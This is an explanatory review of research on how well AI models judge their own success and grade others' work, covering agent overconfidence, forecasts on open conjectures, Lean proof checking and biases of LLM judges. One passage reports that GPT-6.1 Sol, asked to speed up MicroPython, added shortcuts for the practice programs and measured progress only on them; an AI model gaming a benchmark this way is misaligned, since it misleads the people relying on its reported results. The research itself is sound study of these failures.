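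All ten models in Barkan and colleagues' study were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, Claude's estimates fell. The two studies used different models and tasks. Barkan and colleagues also asked the agent doing the work for its estimate, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent that was told to look for signs of confusion. Whether confidence rises or falls may therefore depend on which agent gives the estimate and how that agent is prompted.

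The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on those they failed. Their AUROC therefore improved early in the run, then fell below its starting value as confidence in the failing runs caught up. For four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, the final estimate ranked tasks significantly better than the first. This is some evidence against a general rule that models judge their chances better before starting.

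Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models could learn from failure. They offered each model nine contracts, one at a time, to write short Python functions, paying $1 for a correct function and charging $1 for a wrong one. On average, the model was able to do half the tasks, so it would break even by accepting every contract. If it could predict its success perfectly, it would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The model saw the results of its earlier contracts before choosing whether to accept the next.

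Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and made almost nothing. The models' choices were mostly consistent with their stated probabilities, so the losses came mainly from estimates that were too high. Even the models that became more cautious improved little at predicting which tasks they could do.

### Tests on later models

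Most of the newer models that researchers have tested are still overconfident. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict their success on two sets of command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2, the largest, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set and 15 on the other. The other two, with about 9 billion parameters each, overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B, one of the smaller models, both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 of its own.

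In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) had agents rebuild programs without seeing the original source code, then rate their work from 0 to 100. They compared each rating with the percentage of hidden tests that the new program passed. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by about 20 points on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol also rated itself too highly. Claude Opus 5 was the clear exception, usually underrating its work, typically by more than 10 points. But on php-src, the source code of the PHP programming language, Opus 5 and Sol both rated their work at around 70, when their programs passed only 7% and 14.5% of the hidden tests, respectively.

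The largest recent test comes from *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a set of long engineering tasks such as designing an aircraft or making a program run faster. Fourteen models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, each made eight attempts at every task. After each attempt, the same model read the log and predicted the attempt's score on hidden cases, on a scale where 0 is the starting solution and 100 is an estimate of the best achievable result. On the 21 tasks analyzed, every model's predictions were too high on average, by 13 to 40 points. The models also gave ranges that should have contained the true score 80% of the time. The ranges contained it in 55% of attempts, and the true score was below the range in 44%.

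The agents had test cases to practise on and expected their solutions to score 5.5 points lower on the hidden cases, but the actual drop was 18 points. In one task, GPT-6.1 Sol had to speed up MicroPython, a version of the Python language for small devices. Instead of improving the part that runs every program, it added shortcuts for the practice programs and measured its progress only on them.

Passing the agent's own tests is similarly weak evidence that its code works. *FeatureArc* (2026) tested agents that added features to software in stages. When an agent's own final tests passed, its code passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time. Within the same task and stage, the hidden-test pass rate was 52.9% when the agent's tests passed and 47.9% when they failed.

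Telling agents to check more carefully didn't help on OWE-Bench. Cole and colleagues had agents work for another hour on finished solutions to two of the tasks, with or without an instruction to test every change on the practice cases. Agents with the instruction more often left the solution unchanged, but their scores were no better on average. Rerunning the practice cases can't reveal a fault they don't trigger. The reviewer of the Open Library patch instead found its fault by reading a different part of the program.

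The forecasts were more useful for choosing among attempts. Picking whichever of eight attempts had the highest forecast achieved 41% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one, compared with 50% for picking by the score on the practice cases.

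## A model's forecasts and proofs on open mathematical problems

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers had an answer key or a set of hidden tests before the model gave its estimate. An open mathematical problem has neither, but a model can still state the probability that it will solve the problem. Researchers can score that forecast after the attempt if they can tell whether the model's proof is correct.

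### Forecasts for 100 conjectures

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study shapes. They told it to include only conjectures it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving in one or two focused sessions. They also asked for half to be little known and half moderately well known. On 12 August 2026, the model gave each conjecture a probability between 50% and 99%. By 1 September, instances of the same model had attempted all 100, searching the literature, running calculations and reviewing one another's work.

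Khaitan and colleagues left 13 conjectures out of their main analysis. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, though the model recognised only three of these as solved. Three others did not pose a clear true-or-false question. The study's wording of the last two omitted some conditions, and the model found answers that relied on the omission.

The model solved nine of the remaining 87, or 10.3%. Its forecasts averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions.

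| Forecast | Conjectures | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. Forecasting 10% every time would have scored about 0.09.

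The model often treated a promising simplification as a solution. It estimated an 85% chance of proving that a surface called the critical hyperbolic catenoid has index four. The index counts the independent ways of deforming a surface to reduce its area. The model showed that the conjecture follows if two explicit expressions have the right signs, but it couldn't prove that they do. It estimated a 90% chance of proving another conjecture, which it also reduced to inequalities that it couldn't prove.

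### What an AUROC of 0.714 means in practice

The forecasts were more useful for ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.714 (0.5 is chance). If a mathematician had time to let the model try only 17 of the 87 conjectures, a random choice would include, on average, between one and two that it could solve. The 17 with forecasts of 75% or more included four, a success rate of 24%, compared with 7% for the other 70. But choosing those 17 would miss the other five conjectures the model solved, including one it had rated at only 50%.

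Nine successes are too few to measure the ranking precisely, and they weren't independent. One argument settled two of the conjectures and closely related arguments settled three others, so the nine solutions came from roughly six separate ideas. Khaitan and colleagues calculated a 95% interval for the AUROC that allowed for related problems. It ran from 0.41 to 0.91 across all 92 conjectures that were open at the time of the forecasts, so the ranking may be no better than chance.

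The effort spent on each problem may also have affected the result. Khaitan and colleagues don't report how many attempts or how much computation each conjecture received. If the model worked harder on the ones it rated highly, its forecasts came true partly because of that extra effort.

### Problems chosen by the model

The model's choice of problems doesn't excuse its overconfidence, because a calibrated forecaster that picked only problems it rated above 50% would still solve them as often as it predicted. But the request for 100 such problems may have made the forecasts worse. If the model found only 40 good candidates, it would have had to raise its estimates for 60 others to complete the list. Nearly half of the forecasts in the main analysis were between 50% and 59%, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

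The study also can't show whether low forecasts are accurate. The model might solve 10% of the problems it rates at 10%, or almost none. The model's ranking might look better on a wider range of problems, because hopeless ones are easier to recognise. If the list had included another 87 conjectures that the model rated at 1% and failed to solve, the AUROC would have been about 0.87 with no change in the model's forecasts for the original 87.

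Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, instead drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers. They gave all of them to GPT-5.6 Sol, the unresolved ones to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and those still unresolved to GPT-6 Astra Pro. The models proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples. A new instance of the model that wrote each solution then reviewed it, and 84% passed. About 105 solutions to the 200 conjectures therefore passed review, a much higher rate than nine in 87.

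The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the problems came from different fields and the standards of proof were very different. Jenne and colleagues did not have experts or a proof checker verify the solutions. They also didn't ask for forecasts, so their study can't show whether a model is better calibrated on problems it didn't choose.

### What a proof checker settles

Khaitan and colleagues had the solutions written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean file contains definitions, a formal statement of the theorem and a proof. A small core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and the rules of logic. Formal proof checking therefore provides ground truth that doesn't depend on whether the argument sounds convincing. The study's files contained no unfinished steps and used only the standard axioms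 of mathematics.

But the proof may depend on assumptions written into the theorem. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, lacks much of geometric analysis, so the files for the nine counted solutions take some background results as given. In one file, Lean checks that a conjecture follows from a compactness lemma but doesn't check the lemma itself. A specialist must confirm that such assumptions are true and that they apply to the problem.

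Some counterexamples are simple enough to check without Lean. One conjecture held that a certain weighted surface area, in which points farther from the centre count for less, is below 2 for every convex body in any number of dimensions. For a *d*-dimensional cube extending from −*a* to *a* along each axis, the weighted area is

2*d* · e^(−*a*²/4) · erf(*a*/2)^(*d*−1)

where erf is the error function, a standard function in statistical software. With *d* = 9 and *a* = 2.4, this is about 2.01, so the conjecture is false. The model found a counterexample of this kind while preparing the list, so the result doesn't count towards the nine.

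### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

Lean can verify a proof of a statement, but not that the statement is the intended one, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the formal mathematics blog Xena, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. In a careless version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are natural numbers and n is at least 3. This is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

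A mathematician who knows Lean would notice this mistake quickly, because the statement is two lines long. Other statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions behind its statement take up about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and Xena reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the proof works, since an error in the list would probably make the statement false and therefore impossible to prove.

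Khaitan and colleagues used one model to translate each formal Lean statement back into English and another to look for differences from the written conjecture. This check caught two errors in early drafts, including a missing condition. All 13 final files passed, including four for problems outside the main analysis.

Two of those four were the answers that exploited missing conditions. In one, the conjecture was that functions satisfying a certain equation must be quadratic for every value of a parameter *a* outside the range −2/3 to −1/3. The equation involves the derivatives of an expression raised to the power *a*. When *a* is zero, that power always equals 1, so its derivatives are zero and every function in question satisfies the equation. The model could therefore offer (x² + y²)/2 + x⁴ as a counterexample. The Lean statement matched the written one, but the written one did not exclude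 *a* = 0, an error that could be found only by comparing it with the problem mathematicians meant to pose.

Jenne and colleagues found similar cases in published conjectures. Some of the models' counterexamples were as simple as a single-vertex graph or the trivial group, which has only one element. The models sometimes wrote that the example refuted the conjecture "exactly as stated" and suggested changes to it that would exclude the example. Such an answer can help an author correct the wording, but it shouldn't count as a solution to the intended problem.

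### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the release covered about 9% of them.

A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the total, but that figure counts only errors found within a day. Because one mistake can affect several papers, counting papers that reach compatible conclusions may exaggerate the evidence for them.

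About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three did. Xena's post reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code always covered the main result. The model had formalised the argument for every result in an earlier OpenAI release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

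A reader who wants to rely on the code must also run it, which can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory on the 13 million lines of code. Anthropic had to provide a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The Lean manual recommends extra safeguards for AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed, because the code can exploit bugs or mislead the user about what it proves. Lean's kernel itself recently had a soundness bug, which could let it accept false proofs.

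By mid-November, nobody had systematically run these checks on the October release, although Xena's author saw no reason to expect them to fail. For manuscripts without code, readers have to rely on experts or on other models. When OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems in February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it had already noted that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

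### Models as proof graders

Proofs are harder to grade than short answers, because a solution can reach the right result through an invalid argument. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov and colleagues tested models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) cites this study as finding that leading models often failed to give valid arguments even when their final answers were correct.

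Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, used the same competition to test models as graders. They inserted errors into correct solutions to its six problems, producing 48 solutions with expert grades from 0 to 7. They measured agreement between graders using quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that counts a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point disagreement. Two experts reached 0.76. Every model scored below 0.70, even with a correct solution and a marking scheme to consult. Without either, the best model reached 0.53.

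The models' errors were often too large to be explained by disagreement over partial credit. Given the solution and marking scheme, Kimi-K2.5 gave 2.2 points too many on average and Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.4 too many, even after a majority vote over 16 attempts. Ospanov and colleagues raised Gemini's agreement from 0.45 to 0.63 by having it argue for every possible grade and then rate the arguments. But this method needs a correct solution, so it can't be used on an open problem.

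In a larger test, models had to pass or reject whole proofs. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level in *AdvancedMathBench* and had experts mark each one valid or invalid. The last column counts only rejections whose explanations agreed with the experts' analysis.

| Grader | Valid proofs passed | Invalid proofs passed | Invalid proofs rejected for a sound reason |
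|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 26.7% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 35.0% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 51.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 35.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was one of the best models at writing proofs, second only to GPT-5.5 on the undergraduate problems, but when checking proofs, it accepted most of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 accepted fewer invalid proofs, though it gave an inadequate explanation for about a quarter of its correct rejections. If one in ten submitted proofs were valid, roughly the success rate in Khaitan and colleagues' study, a proof that GPT-5.5 accepted would have about a 25% chance of being valid.

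These error rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues selected plausible proofs on which an automatic grader had given conflicting verdicts. They also tested models older than the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 versions that attempted the random conjectures.

Repeating the review can catch more errors. Kong and colleagues trained a separate grader on expert verdicts and accepted a proof only if it passed all eight of the grader's reviews. If each review had an independent 30% chance of finding a flaw, eight reviews would find it 94% of the time. But more valid proofs would also fail. If each review independently rejected 5% of valid proofs, only 66% would pass all eight. Reviews by the same model are unlikely to be independent, so a flaw the model tends to miss may get past all eight.

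Other recent results are more encouraging, but the samples are small. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of proofs in theoretical computer science, used three separate runs of GPT-5.5 to grade each proof without a reference proof. A proof passed if at least two runs judged it correct. An author checked ten proofs that had passed and found all ten correct. If a quarter of all passed proofs were wrong, a random sample of ten would still have about a 6% chance of containing no wrong ones.

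In *SnapJudge* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol rated the severity of problems in 30 research proofs. Peer reviewers had found a flaw in 17 of them and described the other 13 as correct. A flawed proof received a worse rating than a sound one with probability 0.81. The ratings are accurate enough to help an editor decide which proofs to send to an expert first, but a low severity rating doesn't establish that a proof is correct.

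## GPT-4 as judge and the tests of correctness that followed

GPT-5.5 acted as a judge model when it graded proofs for Kong and colleagues. A judge receives a question, one or more responses and grading instructions in its prompt, and writes a verdict that a program can read. Developers use judges for essays, explanations and other open-ended responses, which a program can't grade by matching them against a short correct answer.

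### From a prompt to a verdict

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) sets out the main formats for using a language model as a judge. The judge can score a single response, such as 7 out of 10, or compare two responses and name the better one or declare a tie. In both formats, the prompt may include a reference answer.

Pairwise comparisons can pick up small differences that separate scores miss, but they require more judgements. Six models make 15 possible pairs, so comparing every pair on 80 questions takes 1,200 judgements, whereas scoring each response separately takes 480.

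A reference answer can stop the response from misleading the judge. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two models' answers to ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair in both orders. In 14 of the 20 judgements, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct, even though it could solve some of the problems when asked separately. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced the failures to 6, but GPT-4 often repeated the mistake in the response it was grading. When the researchers had it solve the problem in a separate prompt and used that solution as the reference, the failures fell to 3. The reference could still be wrong, because it also came from GPT-4.

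A developer can get a probability from the judge by asking it to write one, reading the token probability of its verdict, or repeating the judgement and counting how often the verdict is the same. A score of 7 out of 10 is not a 70% probability that the response is correct. When the judge compares two responses, averaging over both orders helps. If it gives a response an 80% chance of being better when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the average is 65%. Only labels can show whether any of these probabilities are calibrated. A wrong response can also win a comparison if the other response is wrong too.

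### MT-Bench

MT-Bench, the test that made GPT-4 a standard judge, has 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare them in pairs. They also sampled 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the response they prefer. GPT-4 judged the same pairs. The MT-Bench figures below are for the first part of each question.

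| | Agreement with ties included (chance is 33%) | Agreement with ties excluded (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person, MT-Bench | 66% | 85% |
| Two people, MT-Bench | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and a person, Chatbot Arena | 64% | 87% |

GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with one another. On MT-Bench, with ties excluded and chance corrected for as in Cohen's kappa, agreement was 0.70 between GPT-4 and a person and 0.62 between two people.

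The 85% figure leaves out many of the harder cases. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers counted contradictory verdicts as ties. Excluding ties removed about a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and a person, including all those where GPT-4's two verdicts conflicted. Agreement also depended on the gap between the two models, rising from 70% when they were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much better.

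All these figures measure agreement with human preference, not correctness. A voter may prefer a response because it is clear, friendly or detailed, and may not notice that it is wrong. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their single measure combines accuracy with qualities such as relevance and creativity.

The MT-Bench paper's results show how much preference and accuracy can differ. LLaMA-13B, a base model, answered 47.0% of MMLU's exam questions correctly, but its MT-Bench responses averaged only 2.61 out of 10 from GPT-4. A smaller LLaMA, fine-tuned on about 3,000 conversations, got 37.3% on MMLU and 5.95 from GPT-4. The higher score was probably deserved, because base models often ignore instructions and repeat themselves. But anyone who used GPT-4's scores to estimate which model knew more would have chosen the wrong one.

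When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the person GPT-4's judgement. People called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. GPT-4's explanation may have pointed out something they had missed, or it may simply have been persuasive. Without ground truth, the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

### JudgeBench

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeBench*, tested judges on pairs of responses, one right and one wrong. They took hard questions with checkable answers from MMLU-Pro (college-level exam questions), LiveBench (reasoning and mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (programming contests). GPT-4o answered each question several times, and a program marked the answers. They kept only the questions that GPT-4o had answered sometimes correctly and sometimes incorrectly, then paired a right response to each question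 with a wrong one.

Using one model for both responses keeps their style similar, so the judge can't use style to find the right one. It also makes the wrong responses plausible, because they come from a model that sometimes gets the question right. The marking program sometimes marked correct answers wrong because of their formatting, which would have given judges an irrelevant clue. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini mark the answers as well and discarded any on which it and the program disagreed. This left 350 pairs.

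Each judge compared the responses in every pair twice, once in each order. A pair counted as correct if the judge chose the right response both times, or chose it once and declared a tie the other time. Contradictory verdicts counted as wrong. The table gives the percentage of pairs judged correctly. In every row except the first, the judge was instructed to write its own answer before comparing the responses.

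| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked only for its choice | 44.2 | 48.0 | 66.1 | 61.9 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 83.3 | 70.6 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |

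Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o's 50.9% as no better than random guessing. That is true if the guesser picks one response at random and keeps that choice when the order of the responses changes. A judge that guessed again for each order would choose the right response both times on only 25% of the pairs. GPT-4o did better than that, but its verdicts were still of little use.

With the same prompt and the same scoring in both orders, GPT-4o matched the human preference on 79.5% of MT-Bench pairs but identified the correct response on only 56.6% of JudgeBench pairs.

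The reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were much better judges. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest score in the study, but it dates from early 2025 and current models are much stronger, so the best score today is probably higher. Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high improved its score by 20 points on reasoning questions but by less than 5 on knowledge questions, presumably because a judge can't work out a fact it never learned.

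A model's accuracy as a judge was also close to its accuracy in answering the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% of the questions and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly. The two figures differed more within individual subjects. Claude solved 88.1% of the coding problems but picked the right program in only 64.3% of the pairs, while GPT-4o was better at judging mathematics answers (75.0%) than at solving the problems (58.9%).

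Judges had particular trouble with their own mistakes. Tan and colleagues built another 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses, and Claude's score as a judge fell from 64.3% on the original pairs to 44.8% on the new ones. The new pairs were somewhat harder for all five judges, but the other four judges' scores fell by only 1 to 7 points. This is a reason to use a different model as the judge when the aim is to catch errors.

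The researchers also tested reward models, which are trained on human preferences to give each response a numerical score. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model reached 62.3%, compared with 40.9% for the same-sized general-purpose Llama model it is based on. Specialised training can therefore make a small model as good a judge as a much larger one, although 62.3% is still low.

JudgeBench also makes the task easier in one respect, because every pair contains a right response. Someone with an unanswered question can't be sure that any of the responses they have is right. A judge that can usually pick the better of two responses may still accept a wrong one when it sees only that response.

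### Order and length

To isolate the effect of order, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, which gave two responses of similar quality. They then asked each judge to compare the two in both orders.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured whichever came first | Favoured whichever came second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
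| Claude v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0% |

Some of Claude's bias was towards the name "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, Claude favoured the first response only 11.2% of the time and the second 28.7%.

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and declare a winner only if the verdicts agree. This removes the advantage of coming first, but it takes twice as many judgements and turns unstable verdicts into ties rather than helping the judge decide. Adding three example judgements to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, though Zheng and colleagues warn that a more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate.

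Swapping the order of two responses can't remove a judge's bias towards the longer one. Zheng and colleagues tested this bias on 23 responses that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 reworded each list without adding information, and the researchers put the reworded list in front of the original, so a five-item list became ten items that made each point twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each preferred the padded response in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in only 2.

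The effect of padding may depend on the language. KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, added repeated sentences to good responses and had Qwen2.5-7B compare each padded version with the original. The model chose the padded version in 7.5% of the English judgements and 25% of the Hindi ones. Each figure comes from only 40 judgements of ten original responses, so the evidence for a difference between languages is weak. The results do show that a small recent judge can avoid favouring the simplest padding most of the time.

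### Assertive wording

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, tested whether a judge penalises answers containing phrases such as "I think" and "probably". They wrote right and wrong answers to 320 short factual questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). Each answer had an assertive version and a hedged one. GPT-4o-mini, with a reference answer in its prompt, had to choose the more correct of two answers or declare a tie.

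| Pair | Chose assertive | Chose hedged | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged answer correct, assertive answer wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

When both answers were correct, the judge should have declared a tie, but it chose the assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases. However, it chose an assertive wrong answer over a hedged correct one only twice.

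The effect disappeared when the judge instead saw one answer at a time and had to say whether it was correct. It accepted 99.8% of the correct assertive answers and 99.9% of the correct hedged ones. An earlier pilot seemed to show a large penalty for hedging even in this format, with acceptance rates of 95% for assertive answers and 60% for hedged ones. Much of that difference went away once the researchers replaced unnatural sentences, especially in Hindi, so the test's wording had caused part of the apparent bias.

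The judge in this experiment could check every answer against a reference. Without one, it would have more trouble telling which answer was correct, and its verdicts might depend more often on style. Because of this bias, developers who train a model to win comparisons like these also reward it for leaving out honest expressions of doubt.

### Preference for its own text

A judge's bias towards its own writing is harder to isolate. Zheng and colleagues compared each model's win rate as judged by different models and by people. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. The researchers had too little data to draw a conclusion. A cleaner experiment would require rewriting a response in another model's style without changing its quality, which is difficult.

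Panickssery and colleagues documented the bias in 2024, and KC describes it as a preference for text from the judge's own model family. Swapping the order of the responses doesn't address it, but developers can use a judge from a different family or, as in JudgeBench, compare only responses written by the same model.

### Language

Grading responses one at a time avoids the bias towards assertive wording, but it makes differences between languages matter more. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four prompted judges and four reward models the same questions and responses in 23 languages, using professional translations. On a scale of 1 to 5, the judges' average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between the most and least generously graded languages. Hindi and Hebrew were near the top, and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom. Languages with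 less text on the web generally got higher scores, although models tend to perform worse in them.

Comparisons within one language hide this bias because it raises the scores of both responses. One of the reward models ranked 93% of the English pairs and 87% of the Ukrainian pairs correctly. With the same pass mark for all languages, it accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. A score therefore can't be read as the same probability of being correct in every language unless someone has checked it against labels in each. The evaluators rated general quality and safety as well as correctness, so the shift may be larger or smaller for factual questions.

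Setting a separate pass mark for each language would help, but a program would then have to identify the language. When Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi text in English sentences, a standard tool labelled 44% of the mixed prompts as English, and the acceptance rate rose from 50% to 75%.

Language also affects comparisons, though not through a simple preference for English. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) translated 419 pairs of responses, each with one response that follows an instruction better, into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English. Translation changed 10.7% to 14.4% of the verdicts, depending on the judge and the version. All four judges were most accurate in English. With half credit for ties, GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy fell from 78.8% in English to 72.8% in Chinese, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 90.5% to 87.8%.

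Yin also had the judges compare good English responses with Chinese translations of the same responses. The judges declared a tie in 82% to 98% of the comparisons and otherwise chose the Chinese version more often. A language model made the translations, so changes in meaning may have affected some verdicts, but leaving out 19 suspicious items made little difference.

### TASTE

Judges are hardest to test on the questions where they are most needed, those with no checkable answer. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can tell good AI safety research proposals from poor ones. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for experiments, such as one on whether a model could use the traces left by a monitoring system to evade it. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them rated each proposal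 separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals for the same prompt was better only 53% of the time, close to chance. Afterwards, agreement was 68% among judgements made with strong confidence. For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs that one researcher had rated at least two points apart with strong confidence, and limited how often each proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

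The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher in 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Baig and colleagues estimated the human figure from one rating of each proposal, given by researchers who had not discussed it with the person who supplied the label. The human figure is 83% if only the 50 pairs in which one other researcher rated both proposals are counted. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance, and the other models were not clearly different from chance.

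Some familiar biases appeared. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 matched the label on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts. Its overall score implies that it matched only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same prompt.

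More reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

The labels record which proposal an experienced researcher preferred, and that may not be the one that would have led to better research. Suppose one proposal in each pair is truly better, and the labels and the other researchers' ratings each identify it with probability q, with independent mistakes. They would then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 77% when q is about 87%. Even a perfect judge would match only about 87% of the labels. If researchers tend to make the same mistakes, the labels could be less than 87% accurate and still agree with the other ratings 77% of the time.

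## Judges grading finance questions they cannot answer

In JudgeBench, models judged answers to a set of questions about as accurately as they answered the questions. This suggests that a judge goes wrong mainly on the questions it can't answer. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels* by recording whether the judge had answered each question correctly. The figures that follow come from the paper's April 2026 revision.

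### The questions and the expert labels

Some of the questions came from MT-Bench, which supplies reference answers written by GPT-4 for its mathematics and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues checked the references for 40 of these questions and found 15 that were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3), which is 3. GPT-4 made a sign error, got zero and concluded that the three points lie on a line. The researchers corrected all 15 references by hand.

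They also worked with analysts at a financial services company to write 160 new questions with answers, in 80 two-part conversations. Each question took about an hour. In one, a company leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year. The model must show the effect on the company's 2023 accounts under IFRS 16, the international accounting standard for leases. A simplified rule for low-value items spreads the total of $21,000 evenly over the two years, so the expense for the nine months in 2023 is $7,875. The company has paid only $3,000, so it must record the other $4,875 as owed. A model that doesn't apply the rule can get the wrong answer even if its arithmetic is correct.

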